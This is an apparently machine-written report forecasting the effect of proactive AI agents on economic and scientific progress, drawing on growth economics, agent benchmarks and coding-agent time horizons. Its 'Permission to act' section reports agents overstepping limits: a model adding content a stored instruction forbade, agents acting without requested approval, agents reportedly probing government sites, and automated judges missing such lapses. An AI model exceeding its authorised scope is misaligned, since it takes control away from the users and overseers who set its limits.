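# How much proactive AI agents could speed up human progress over the next ten years

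## What is being forecast, and how progress is measured

Proactive AI watches a situation, decides that something needs doing and starts on it without being asked. Most AI in use in 2026 is reactive. A chatbot answers when someone types a question. An AI agent (a program that uses software tools to work through a task of several steps) may run alone for hours, but only after someone gives it the task.

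In their Big Think essay *Today’s AI is built to respond. The future belongs to proactive systems*, Kiara Nirghin and Nikhara Nirghin (2026) ask how even a partial realisation of proactive AI over the next decade would affect the rate of human progress. They expect laboratories to run at the pace of machines and governments to respond in hours to problems that now take them months. They offer no measurements to support this and no unit for measuring progress, so the question has to be made more precise before anyone can answer it.

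### Four requirements, and a partial version of them

The Big Think essay lists four requirements for a proactive system. It must continuously follow the user's email, calendar, documents and other authorised sources. It must keep a lasting model of the user's goals, including ones the user has never stated. It must have authority to act within agreed limits without approval for each action, with set points at which it hands the decision back and logs that let people find and reverse mistakes. Finally, it must learn from outcomes. For example, after moving a meeting, it finds out whether the move caused a clash and adjusts.

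In March 2026 the Nirghins knew of no deployed system that combined all four. They blamed this on systems design, cost and governance more than on any lack of intelligence in the models. They expected limited proactivity inside companies within a few years and a general version to take longer.

Partial realisation can therefore mean that proactive AI works fully in some fields and hardly at all in others, or that it spreads widely with some of the four abilities missing. For example, a system that reads every incoming message and drafts replies, but may not send them, has perception without authority. The difference matters because, in the essay's formula, the value of proactive AI is the product of four quantities: understanding of the user's goals, quality of monitoring, capability to act and rate of learning. If any one of these is close to zero, so is the total. If the formula is even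 roughly right, a system with three of the four abilities gives much less than three quarters of the benefit, and a few fields with all four could matter more than many fields with two.

### Whether human attention is the limit

The Nirghins argue mainly that human attention now limits what AI can do. A reactive system produces nothing until someone notices a problem, remembers that AI could help and describes the problem well. They illustrate this with an office worker who uses ChatGPT for 4 hours a week, leaving it idle for the other 164. They say a proactive assistant would produce value in all 168 hours, and they put the gap between the two at "orders of magnitude".

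In the example, hours of AI use rise 42-fold (168 divided by 4), which is less than the 100-fold increase that two orders of magnitude would mean. Even a 42-fold gain assumes that every added hour is worth as much as the four the worker chose, although people probably turn to AI first where it helps them most. It also depends on starting from very little use. A worker who already had AI running for 40 hours a week could increase those hours at most 4.2-fold. The gain could exceed 42-fold if a proactive system ran many copies of itself at once or caught problems the worker would never have asked about, but showing this would take a separate argument about the value of the work, which the example does not contain.

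Checking the work takes attention too. In the essay, people move from operating the system to governing it, which means setting objectives and reviewing outcomes. Suppose the worker still has 4 hours a week to spare and needs six minutes to check each hour of the assistant's output. Those 4 hours are enough to check 40 hours of AI work, a tenfold gain. If each check takes fifteen minutes, they are enough for only 16 hours, a fourfold gain. Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), an economic model of how AI could speed up research, treats verification as a separate task that people add wherever a single mistake can ruin the result. How much time they spend on it depends on how well AI can check its own work.

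Human attention still limits progress. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, observes that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people must still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Proactive AI is an attempt to automate such decisions. The Nirghins are wrong to treat attention as the last obstacle. Once AI can start work without being asked, the next slowest step limits the pace, and that may be an experiment, a regulator's approval or a colleague's signature.

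### Measures of progress

The usual measure of progress is gross domestic product (GDP), which Equitable Growth's *Looking beyond GDP when measuring welfare* defines as the value of all final goods and services that a country produces in a year. Dividing GDP by the population gives GDP per person, a rough measure of average income. GDP per person can rise because people work longer or because firms buy more machines, so economists also calculate total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. TFP comes closest to what people mean by technical progress, but economists can't observe it directly. They estimate its growth by subtracting the contributions of labour and capital from the growth in output. Direct measures, such as life expectancy, crop yields and the number of transistors on a chip, don't depend on prices.

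*When GDP Misleads* (Trammell and Jones, 2026) describes omissions from GDP such as new goods, better quality and things that people value but do not buy in a market. One of its examples is Nathan Rothschild, who was enormously rich but died of an infection in 1836, before antibiotics existed. Faster, Please!'s *Measuring human welfare in the Age of AI* reports another, an imaginary economy in which output of ordinary goods grows by 5% a year and live entertainment by only 1%. As ordinary goods become plentiful, people spend a growing share of their income on string quartets, and measured GDP growth falls towards 1%. If nobody had invented the string quartet, GDP would have kept growing at 5%, so an invention that made people better off lowered the growth rate.

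Trammell and Jones propose inferring welfare from what people will pay for a small reduction in their risk of death. They find that the value of an average American's remaining lifetime may have risen more than fivefold since 1940, while conventional calculations show roughly a doubling. But if the right interest rate is 4 percentage points above the Treasury bill rate they used, their method shows a fall of more than half. Because changing one input can turn a large gain into a loss, this measure cannot yet replace GDP in a ten-year forecast.

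It is safer to supplement GDP and TFP with direct measures of progress, especially in health. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) forecasts little extra economic growth from AI in the medium term, but says better health could be the larger benefit. A treatment that added years of healthy life would be progress even if GDP hardly changed.

### What different growth rates would mean

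Average income in the United States has grown by about 2% a year since 1870, as Charles Jones notes. At that rate, income multiplies by 7.2 in a century. The same rise in ten years would require growth of about 22% a year, eleven times the historical rate. The table gives some rates in between, each held for ten years.

| Growth per year | Income after ten years (start = 1) | Income relative to the 2% path | Years at 2% for the same rise |
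|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.22 | 1.00 | 10 |
| 3% | 1.34 | 1.10 | 15 |
| 4% | 1.48 | 1.21 | 20 |
| 10% | 2.59 | 2.13 | 48 |
| 22% | 7.30 | 5.99 | 100 |

Raising annual growth from 2% to 3% would leave people about 10% richer after a decade than they would otherwise have been. Most of them might not notice, but economists would consider it remarkable, because it fits fifteen years of ordinary growth into ten. Small differences also add up if they last. Benjamin Jones compares growth of 1.8% a year with 2.6%. After ten years the faster path is only 8% ahead, but after 150 years it has multiplied living standards nearly fiftyfold, against about fifteenfold on the slower one. He calls AI with an effect of that size "economically meaningful", and reserves "transformative" for a tenfold rise in the rate of progress. A tenfold rise from 2% would be 20% a year, which is close to a century of growth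 in a decade.

The 2% growth trend is also an unreliable baseline. Electric light, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet arrived without permanently changing it. Conversable Economist suggests that all of these inventions may have been necessary just to keep growth at 2%. If so, AI could help the economy a great deal without changing the trend, because growth would have slowed without it. A forecast of AI's effect is therefore a comparison with an economy without AI, which nobody will ever observe.

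### How one slow step limits the whole

Much of the disagreement about AI and growth comes down to a piece of arithmetic about work that has several steps. Let a project take one unit of time from start to finish. AI speeds up a share p of that time by a factor s and leaves the rest alone. The untouched part still takes 1 − p. The faster part used to take p and now takes p/s. The project as a whole therefore takes (1 − p) + p/s, and its speed rises by the inverse of that:

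speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI makes 80% of a project's elapsed time ten times faster, the project takes 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28 of its original time, so it runs about 3.6 times faster. However much AI speeds up that 80%, the other 20% takes as long as before, so the project can never run more than 5 times faster. Computer scientists call this rule Amdahl's law. The step that does not speed up is the bottleneck, which Charles Jones calls a weak link.

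The share p refers to elapsed time, which can differ greatly from the share of working hours. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Imas describes a software developer who writes code twice as fast but still has to wait for code reviews, attend meetings and coordinate with teammates. If writing code takes up most of the developer's working hours but only a quarter of the time from idea to release, doubling coding speed makes the whole process 1.14 times as fast.

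Starting without a request could also save the most time when work waits long to begin. Suppose a software fault goes unnoticed for nine days and then takes one day to repair. A reactive tool that repaired it instantly would cut the total from ten days to nine. A proactive system that noticed it at once, but repaired it no faster than a person, would cut the total to one day. If there were instead one day of waiting and nine days of laboratory work, noticing at once would save only a tenth of the time. The Nirghins' argument can therefore be right in one field and nearly irrelevant in another, depending on how much of the total time passes before anyone starts.

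Benjamin Jones builds the same idea into a model of research, with one change: he measures shares of cost where Amdahl's law uses shares of time. About a third of research spending goes on things other than labour. Suppose that machines did all the tasks behind that third and became infinitely productive at them. The time formula with p = 1/3 would allow a 1.5-fold gain. Jones gets 2.25, because a laboratory that no longer pays for those tasks can move the money to the tasks that people do, and this contributes a second factor of 1.5. If AI covers only half of the non-labour tasks, since it cannot stand in for buildings or particle accelerators, the gain falls to 1.44. (These figures assume an elasticity of substitution of one half, which means that more of one task makes up only poorly for less of another.)

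In this model, the number of tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does them. If infinitely capable AI also takes over a quarter of the tasks that human researchers now do, the gain is at most fourfold. If it takes over nine tenths, the limit is 225-fold. This is discouraging for a partial version of proactive AI within any one field, because most of the gain comes only when few tasks are left to humans.

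### Research that gets harder

Even a large and lasting increase in research effort may not produce a lasting increase in growth. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) treat growth as the effective number of researchers multiplied by their productivity. If the number of researchers doubles and growth stays the same, their productivity must have halved. Doubling the density of transistors on a computer chip took more than 18 times as many researchers at the time of the study as in the early 1970s. Economists use the term "diminishing returns to research" when each further advance takes more effort than the last.

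The pattern also appears in other fields, though less consistently. According to Conversable Economist's *Is It Getting Harder for Research to Boost Productivity* (2020), research productivity in new drugs fell by a factor of 11 up to 2007, then partly recovered, leaving an overall decline of a factor of 5 by 2014. MIT Sloan reports that productivity in cancer research rose between 1975 and the mid-1980s, then fell. For the US economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues conclude that research effort must double every 13 years to keep income per person growing at a constant rate. That is about 70% more effort each decade. If the human research workforce stopped growing and AI supplied the missing 70% by 2036, income per person would keep growing at its current rate.

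"Effort" here means the effective number of researchers, which, as the OECD explains, is total research spending divided by a scientist's wage, so it also covers equipment and materials. This measure will fit AI badly, because an AI system that did a scientist's work for a hundredth of the wage would add almost nothing to the count, and any advance it made would look like a rise in research productivity.

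Bloom and colleagues acknowledge several gaps in their case. GDP may miss the value of free online services, chips may be unusual because they are nearing physical limits, and the economy may be finding plenty of ideas but doing a poor job of turning them into products. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) develop the last point in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, using records of US firms from 1977 to 2021. They use patents as a proxy for ideas and examine separately two links that the earlier study combined, the one from research to ideas and the one from ideas to growth.

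Patents per dollar of research rose over the period, and patents became more responsive to research spending. In the late 1970s, a firm that spent 1% more on research later obtained 0.26% more patents; by 2016 the figure was 0.48%. If the same relationship held for large changes, doubling the research budget would have brought 20% more patents in the late 1970s and 39% more in 2016. Firms with more new patents also kept growing faster than others, but the growth left over after accounting for patents declined. These estimates are not causal. They also miss ideas that are never patented, which may be the ones that matter most for growth and could be getting scarcer.

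Fort and colleagues, like their predecessors, find that research spending rose threefold while growth in sales per worker stayed roughly flat. The two studies disagree about where the gains from research are lost, and a forecast of AI's effect depends on which is right. The Economic Innovation Group, where Goldschlag works, points out that if Bloom and colleagues are right, a vast supply of artificial researchers is just what the economy lacks. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* instead places the obstacle in markets, where innovative firms struggle to sell what they invent and to win customers from older rivals. In that case, AI that doubled the flow of discoveries would speed up only the first stage of turning ideas into income, and the slower stage of selling them would limit the gains.

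## Assistants that act without being asked

The Nirghins' office assistant already exists in experimental form. Since 2025, research groups have published benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring rule) for such agents. The scores roughly indicate how much of proactive AI works today and which parts lag.

### How a proactive agent works

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive Agent*, describe a simple design that runs as a loop:

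1. Software on the user's computer reports an event, such as a new email or a change of web page.
2. The agent adds the event to its memory, alongside what the user has been doing and which programs are open.
3. It predicts either a task that the user would want done or no task at all.
4. If it predicts a task, it offers to do it. Otherwise it stays silent.
5. The user accepts or refuses. After a yes, the agent carries out the task with its software tools.
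6. The user's answer and the results of any work go into the memory, and the loop starts again with the next event.

In one example, John emails to propose a meeting at a Starbucks at 3 p.m. on October 9. The agent reads the email and asks whether it should schedule the meeting.

This agent can only offer help or keep quiet. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent with more options: it may prepare material without showing it, suggest something for the user to review, or act without asking. It also decides separately when to do the work and when to present it. Suppose a researcher is running a large experiment at 9 p.m. and the agent notices that the paper still lacks some smaller experiments. Running them immediately would take computing power from the main experiment, so the agent waits until the researcher has gone to bed, runs them overnight and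 presents a summary in the morning.

### When an interruption is worth its cost

Eric Horvitz gave an influential rule for when software should act without being asked in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). In a mixed-initiative system, either the person or the software can take the next step. Under his rule, the software should take it only when the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm from interruption and error.

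A simple version of the rule needs four numbers. Let p be the probability that the user wants the help, B the benefit if they do, C the cost of the interruption, and E the cost of putting things right if they don't. The agent should go ahead when

p × B > C + (1 − p) × E

The meeting with John can serve as an example, with invented figures. Scheduling it saves the user 5 minutes. Asking first takes 1 minute of the user's attention, and a wrong guess does no further harm, so C is 1 and E is 0. Asking is worthwhile when 5p is more than 1, which means p is above 20%. Booking the meeting without asking interrupts nobody, but an unwanted booking takes 10 minutes of apologies and corrections, so C is 0 and E is 10. Booking is better than asking when 10 × (1 − p) is less than 1, which means p is above 90%. The agent should therefore stay silent when p is below 20%, ask when it is between 20% and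 90%, and book without asking when it is above 90%.

If a mistake wasted an hour, the agent would need to be more than 98% sure before acting alone. An assistant that makes suggestions therefore needs only moderate accuracy, but one that acts without approval has to be right nearly every time.

The rule also assumes that the agent knows what could go wrong. Kaur, Lyu and Shah argue in *Knowing Isn't Understanding* (2025) that an agent can assign probabilities only to possibilities included in its picture of the task. If that picture leaves out an important risk, the agent can be confident and still have no good reason to act. They draw on philosophy and research about initiative at work, but report no experiment measuring how often this happens.

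### Finding the need

Lu and colleagues tested agents on 233 events based on real computer use in programming, writing and daily life. A separate model, trained on human judgments, predicted whether a user would accept each offer of help. The best agent scored 66.47% on F1, a measure that combines the share of offers that users would accept with the share of users' needs that the agent detects. Extra training on examples of proactive help raised the score of one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, from 55.06% to 66.25%.

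The agent in that test received the relevant events in order, but in *Beyond Reactivity*, Pasternak, Rajagopal and colleagues (2025) made an agent search for them. For each of 1,000 test cases, they invented an office worker with about 79 emails, calendar entries and other documents, a few of which revealed an important problem such as a missed deadline. The agent had to find those documents, name the problem and choose the one action, out of about 25, that would solve it.

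GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, two of the strongest models of autumn 2025, both scored 40% on choosing the action. They scored 42% and 43% on naming the problem, which suggests that they lost most of their points before they had to choose an action. GPT-5 found 59% of the relevant documents and Opus 4.1 found 41%. Three people who read a much shorter version, without the irrelevant documents, averaged 71% on naming the problem and 67% on choosing the action. This suggests that much of the difficulty lies in the amount of material, but nobody tested people on the full version, so it doesn't show that they would beat the models.

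Users also reveal needs in ordinary conversation. *ProactBench* (Harfi, Salimi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who has finished planning an event and mentions loading the car after work. Most assistants would wish the user luck, but a better one would suggest packing in reverse order, so that the equipment needed first comes out first. Across 198 conversations and 16 models, the best model passed 72.9% of tests in which a single early detail pointed to the need. When the user had declared the task finished, as in the car example, the best model (GPT-5.5) passed only 37.2%, and 14 of the 16 passed fewer than 20%.

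This weakness may be easier to fix than it looks. Harfi and colleagues showed one model the scoring rule and asked people to compare its replies with the replies it gave without the rule. Leaving ties aside, people preferred the replies given with the rule in 80% of 144 comparisons. The model could already give this kind of help, and did so once the rule made clear that it was wanted. Scores on finished tasks were only loosely related to general ability. Their average correlation with six standard benchmarks was 0.51, while those benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.64 to 0.97. A stronger model will not necessarily show this behaviour, so developers may have to train for it directly.

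All of these tests use invented situations at least in part. Tang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *ProAgentBench*, instead recorded more than 500 hours of computer use, mostly by students, and looked at the moments when people asked an AI model for help. The best model, given the preceding five minutes of activity, identified the right category of request 38.2% of the time. A small model that learned from 741 real examples reached 42.1%. The strongest models of 2026 were not tested and might do better. The method also counts only the needs for which people asked for help, a limit that better models won't remove. An agent would get no credit for spotting a problem the user had missed, although this ability is one of the main benefits the Nirghins hope for.

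### Timing and restraint

Tang and colleagues also tested whether models could tell when to offer help. Help was needed in about half of the test moments, so guessing would score 50%. The best model without special training, DeepSeek V3.2, scored 64.4%. Training on the 741 real examples raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 57.3% to 74.0%, but training on the same number of artificial examples raised it only to 62.1%. People ask for help in bursts with long gaps between them, and the artificial data lacked this pattern.

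An assistant with an accuracy of 64% can still make mostly unwelcome interruptions. DeepSeek V3.2 detected 81% of the moments when people wanted help, but its scores imply that it also interrupted at about 52% of the moments when they didn't. In everyday work, people want help much less than half of the time. If they wanted it at one moment in ten and the model's error rates stayed the same, they would welcome only about 15% of its interruptions. That is below the 20% at which asking saved more time than it took in the example of John's meeting. On those figures, an assistant that asked sixty questions a day would take up an hour of attention and save 45 minutes. The false-alarm rate in everyday work would probably be lower, because Tang and colleagues chose moments when people seemed to want help but didn't.

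Newer models still tend to do too much. *HALO* (Pei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) placed ten models in simulated personal environments with email, a calendar, chat, contacts, a wallet and stored files. At each test point, the model saw what had happened so far, could look up more information, and then had to decide whether to intervene. Twenty annotators judged 8,000 responses. They accepted 72.88% of those from Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best model, 69.75% of those from Claude Opus 5.5, and 30.38% of those from the weakest model. Of the rejected responses, 61.20% came too early or went too far.

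Gemini 3.8 Flash took no action 30% of the time, while the older Gemini 3.1 Pro did so only 4% of the time. When Pei and colleagues could compare the two at the same points, Gemini 3.1 Pro's intervention rate was 29 percentage points higher and its acceptance rate among annotators was 15 points lower. But intervening less does not always explain a better score, since a larger, newer Qwen model intervened more often than a small one and also had a higher acceptance rate. In general, help was better when the model had looked things up. Annotators accepted 59.0% of reminders when the model had read a relevant record or file, and 40.8% when it had not.

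Scheduling is harder still. Oh and colleagues built Proactivity-Gym, a simulation with ten scenarios that each last seven to ten days. A simulated user reacts to the agent's actions, and each scenario has three versions of the user with different preferences. The researchers tested nine models in 23 configurations, each a combination of a model and the software that gives it tools and memory. Claude Opus 5 put urgent work first and postponed competing tasks in 51.7% of cases. Every other model scored below 20%.

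### Carrying out the task

An agent that identifies the right need at the right moment still has to do the work. *UniClawBench* (Chen, Duan and colleagues, 2026) tested only this step, using 400 tasks requested by a simulated user. The agents used live websites, real software and local files, and the user could give feedback twice. Running in the open-source assistant OpenClaw, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 47.5% of the tasks, the highest rate among ten models.

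Opus 4.8's partial score was 70%, so it often did most of a task but failed to finish. It completed 82.5% of tasks that involved open-ended investigation, but only 17.5% of those that depended on images, video or sound. The surrounding software also mattered, since the same model completed only 38.5% of the tasks with a lighter assistant called Nanobot.

Proactivity-Gym measures several abilities in the same runs, which makes it more useful for finding the weakest one than separate benchmarks, whose scores don't share a scale. Claude Opus 5 scored 65.1 out of 100 on finding needs and doing useful work. It did worse on scheduling, at 51.7%, and on choosing how far to go without approval, where it matched the user's preference 52.4% of the time. When Oh and colleagues let GPT-5.6 Sol reason for longer, its score for useful work rose from 50.0 to 58.9, while its scores for respecting the user's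 limits levelled off. But larger models did better on every measure than smaller ones from the same family.

Current agents therefore seem weakest at judging when to act and how far to go, at least in personal assistance. Their ability to carry out tasks may improve sooner, because the length of software tasks that AI can complete has been growing quickly. Agents also still have serious difficulty finding the problem in long collections of documents.

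### Preparing answers in advance

By the Nirghins' count, an office worker's AI sits idle for 164 hours a week. In *Anticipate and Learn*, Hu, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested what an assistant can do with such time. Between messages, their system, ProAct, predicts what the user may ask next. It drops predictions it is less than 60% confident in and scores the rest from 0 to 100 on four criteria: relevance to the user, how much information the assistant still lacks, how much the work would add to its memory, and timeliness. It prepares material for a prediction only if the average score is at least 60.

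Suppose a user has just scheduled a project review for the next morning. ProAct predicts with 90% confidence that the user will need slides, and it gives the idea four scores: 95, 80, 90 and 95. The average is 90, so ProAct gathers the progress notes and risks and prepares the slides. It then decides whether to show them immediately, hold them for a later reply or store them silently.

Hu and colleagues compared three versions of the assistant in 200 simulated conversations. The reactive version averaged 8.11 turns to cover everything the user needed to know, and ProAct averaged 6.91, a reduction of 14.8%. The share of unsupported claims fell from 13.2% to 9.5%. The third version worked during idle time without predicting what the user would need. It used about 70,000 extra tokens per conversation (a token is a word or part of one) and reduced the number of turns by less than 1%.

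That last result suggests that not every idle hour is worth as much as an hour of requested work. Idle time was useful only when ProAct could predict what to do with it, and it predicted 703 of the 1,572 needs that the test's designers considered predictable. More computing gave diminishing returns. As the budget for background searches rose from 4 to 16, ProAct predicted more needs, but the number of turns stopped falling steadily. In the main test, it used about 93,000 extra tokens for each turn it saved.

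The time saved is also modest. If conversations with an assistant took up a tenth of someone's working hours, and time fell in proportion to the number of turns, 14.8% fewer turns would free about 1.5% of their working hours. The test covers only conversations with simulated users about known facts. An assistant that worked overnight on a large task, such as running experiments, could save much more time.

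People seem to want help that arrives later. Oh and colleagues asked 30 students and professionals to judge written scenarios. Only 26.7% of responses accepted correct help that competed with the user's current work, while 97.8% accepted help that was prepared in off-hours but needed correction the next morning. Even when immediate help needed only ten minutes of review and conflicted with nothing, 64.4% of responses favoured the later version. An assistant could therefore be quite error-prone and still be welcome if it worked in the background and left its results for review.

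### Products and the missing field evidence

Several products already start work without a new request. ChatGPT Pulse, which OpenAI introduced in September 2025, researches topics overnight based on a user's earlier chats and presents the results the next day. OpenClaw runs on the user's own devices and can make scheduled checks, send reminders and carry out tasks. Hermes, another personal agent, also writes reusable procedures for itself and builds a profile of the user over many sessions.

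According to Hu and colleagues, OpenClaw and Hermes still start most of their work from schedules, routines or instructions that the user has set up. This saves people from asking for the same thing every morning, but someone must first notice that a task is worth repeating. These products therefore only partly remove the limit of human attention that the Nirghins describe.

None of these studies measures how many hours a proactive assistant saves people in their own jobs. Hu and colleagues count turns with simulated users, and Pei and colleagues count acceptable responses in invented situations. Tang and colleagues recorded real work but did not give participants a proactive assistant, leaving trials of a deployed one to future research. The evidence so far covers what agents can do in tests. An estimate of their effect on output would need to subtract the time people spend reviewing suggestions,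 correcting mistakes and recovering from interruptions.

### Permission to act

In HALO, models sometimes found a restriction and broke it anyway. In one scenario, a stored instruction allowed the assistant to send a family member only the words "kitchen sneakers". Claude Opus 5.5 read the instruction, then added a name, a location and a request. Qwen 3.8 27B, a weaker model overall, sent just the two words, which the annotator accepted. When annotators rejected an action that an agent had taken at the right time, they judged it excessive in 76% of cases.

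Overstepping reduces trust in an agent even when nothing goes wrong. Participants in the study by Oh and colleagues read logs in which an agent did its tasks correctly but sometimes acted without the approval the user had asked for. In one log, it asked first, then acted without permission, then went back to asking. Average trust started at 4.43 out of 5 and finished at 3.43, although participants considered the last action appropriate. Across the logs, trust fell by 1.86 points after a lapse and rose by only 1.27 when the agent behaved properly again.

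Automated checks may not detect when an agent chooses the wrong degree of independence. The AI judges in the same project rated Claude Opus 5 at 4.72 out of 5 for being understandable and 4.60 for competence, even though it often made this mistake. A developer who relied on such judges could train agents that do good work but that people are unwilling to let work unsupervised.

Developers face the same difficulty on a larger scale. OpenAI paused some work on its most capable models after its agents exceeded their permitted scope in 2026, according to the Associated Press (2026) in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...*. It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters (2026) in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests,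 WSJ reports*.

A pause of a few weeks or months would hardly change a forecast for 2036. But if agents continue to exceed their authority, users, employers and regulators would insist on approving each action, which could hold back the gains for much longer. Preparation and research are likely to benefit first because they need less permission than payments, messages or changes to shared files.

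### How close today's systems come

Against the Nirghins' four requirements, the systems of October 2026 score unevenly. The ratings below are judgements, since no benchmark measures all four.

| Requirement | What exists | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous monitoring | Agents can follow email, calendars, files and screens, but they miss evidence in large collections | Mostly met |
| A lasting model of the user's goals | Agents keep memories between sessions; ProAct foresaw fewer than half of the predictable needs in its test | Partly met |
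| Authority to act within limits | The software allows it, but the best agent in Proactivity-Gym matched the user's preferred limits only about half the time | Partly met |
| Learning from outcomes | Agents can store feedback, but there is little evidence that it makes their later decisions better | Barely met |

Learning has the lowest rating partly because researchers have hardly measured it. HALO resets the environment before every decision, so an agent cannot benefit from earlier mistakes. Proactivity-Gym lets feedback build up over several days but has no separate score for learning from it. Weak learning would limit the value of the whole system under the Nirghins' formula.

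A field trial could change this assessment more than another benchmark would. It would give some office workers a proactive assistant and others a reactive one built on the same model. Over several months, it would compare how much work each group finished and the total hours spent, including review and correction. If the proactive group clearly gained more, and the gap widened as the assistants learned, that would be good reason to expect large effects from personal assistance before 2036. On present evidence, proactive assistants offer modest savings in conversation and do useful preparation overnight, but people still have to check most of their work.

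## Software development

Coding agents have worked with little supervision for longer than agents in any other field. Most are still reactive, because a developer assigns each task. But a request that takes a few minutes to write can start hours of work, so the time spent assigning tasks no longer limits how much code a team produces. Software therefore gives the best evidence so far of what slows a field down once that limit is gone.

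Developers save their work in small bundles called commits. They gather commits into a pull request, a proposed change that a colleague normally reviews before it joins the main code. From time to time they package the code as a release, a numbered version for people to use.

### How long a task an agent can complete

METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, rates models by their time horizon, which is the length of task they can complete at a stated success rate. A task's length is the time a skilled person would need to do it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks, and records how long they take. It runs an agent six times on each task, then fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the task's length. The 50%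 time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the agent works, and an agent that succeeds is usually several times faster than a person.

GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a 50% horizon of 3.5 minutes in the figures that METR (2026) published in January. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 60 minutes in February 2025, and GPT-5 reached 214 minutes that August. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives later values from METR's data file as of October 6, 2026. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

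| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |

Estimates of the growth rate differ a good deal. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months (196 days) since 2019. In January 2026, METR estimated a doubling time of 131 days for the period since 2023 and 89 days for the period since 2024. Progress may well have sped up, but the choice of tasks also affects the result. METR had just enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228, which made the trend steeper by lowering the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raising GPT-5's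 by 55%. With the old tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days instead of 89.

Doubling every 196 days multiplies the horizon by 3.6 in a year, while doubling every 89 days multiplies it by 17. The difference matters less over ten years, because at either rate the horizon would reach a month of work (160 hours) well before 2036. Starting from Opus 4.6's 12 hours, the 50% horizon would get there in early 2028 at the slower rate and in early 2027 at the faster one. The 80% horizon, starting from 70 minutes, would get there in late 2029 or late 2027. A forecast for 2036 therefore depends more on whether the trend continues and whether METR's tasks resemble real work.

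METR can no longer measure the strongest models well. When it added Claude Mythos Preview on May 8, 2026, it warned that readings above 16 hours are unreliable, and by October 6 it had logged no newer reading. In the January set, only 31 of the 228 tasks took people 8 hours or more, and METR had timed people on just 5 of those and estimated the rest. Once an agent completes nearly every task in the set, it fails too rarely to show where its success rate drops to half. The range for Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 60.6 hours, already reflects this problem.

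### Why a 50% success rate is not enough

Someone who hands over a task without planning to check the result needs an agent that succeeds much more than half the time. Suppose a project has five steps and fails if any step fails. If each step independently has a 50% chance of success, the agent completes the project 3% of the time. If each has an 80% chance, it completes the project 33% of the time.

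The 80% horizon is therefore a better guide to unsupervised work. For Opus 4.6 it is about a tenth of the 50% horizon. Between the two Claude models in the table, the 80% horizon rose by 43% while the 50% horizon more than doubled. The confidence intervals are too wide to conclude much from this one comparison, and METR finds that the two horizons have grown at similar rates over longer periods. An 80% success rate still means one failure in five, and if Opus 4.6's curve keeps the same shape at higher success rates, the model would reach 95% only on tasks of about five minutes. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

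An agent's failures are concentrated in certain tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A team that learned which tasks an agent could do might delegate those safely, but retrying would not help with the tasks it always fails.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs. They come with clear instructions, and a program can score the result. The people METR timed had never seen the code, so a two-hour task would take a new contractor about two hours, but probably take less time for someone who knows the project. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of running automatic tests.

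Low reliability matters less when software can check the work. The port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, to the programming language Rust is an extreme example. It covered 535,496 lines in 11 days, with one engineer supervising. Reading that much code at one line per second would take 149 hours, or more than 13 hours a day, so most of the checking had to be automatic.

A port suits such checks unusually well. The old program defines what the new one should do, and its tests can run again after every change. Nobody has to decide which features to build or find people who want them. Passing every test still doesn't prove that the port is correct, because the tests may not cover every fault. The Bun port is better treated as an upper limit than as a typical case for new products, where much of the work is deciding what "correct" means.

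### Faster coding at one company

Early field evidence gave little reason to expect large gains. In METR's randomised trial of early 2025, experienced open-source developers were 19% slower when they used AI. They used much weaker tools than today's, so the trial is now mainly of historical interest, but it showed that an AI's high test scores do not guarantee faster work.

A later study, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked staff to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company put no limit on spending on AI tools. Average monthly pull requests per developer more than doubled, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

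Not all of that rise was due to AI. He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. In their main estimate, AI raised output to 1.46 times its earlier level. Starting to use AI raised output by only about 12%, and most of the gain came as developers used it more. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The company did not assign the tools at random, and other statistical methods gave smaller effects, one of them too uncertain to rule out zero.

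Developers don't seem to have split their work into smaller pieces to meet the target, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. The number of pull requests that added features rose an estimated 2.1-fold per developer, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. Nobody measured what the extra code was worth to customers.

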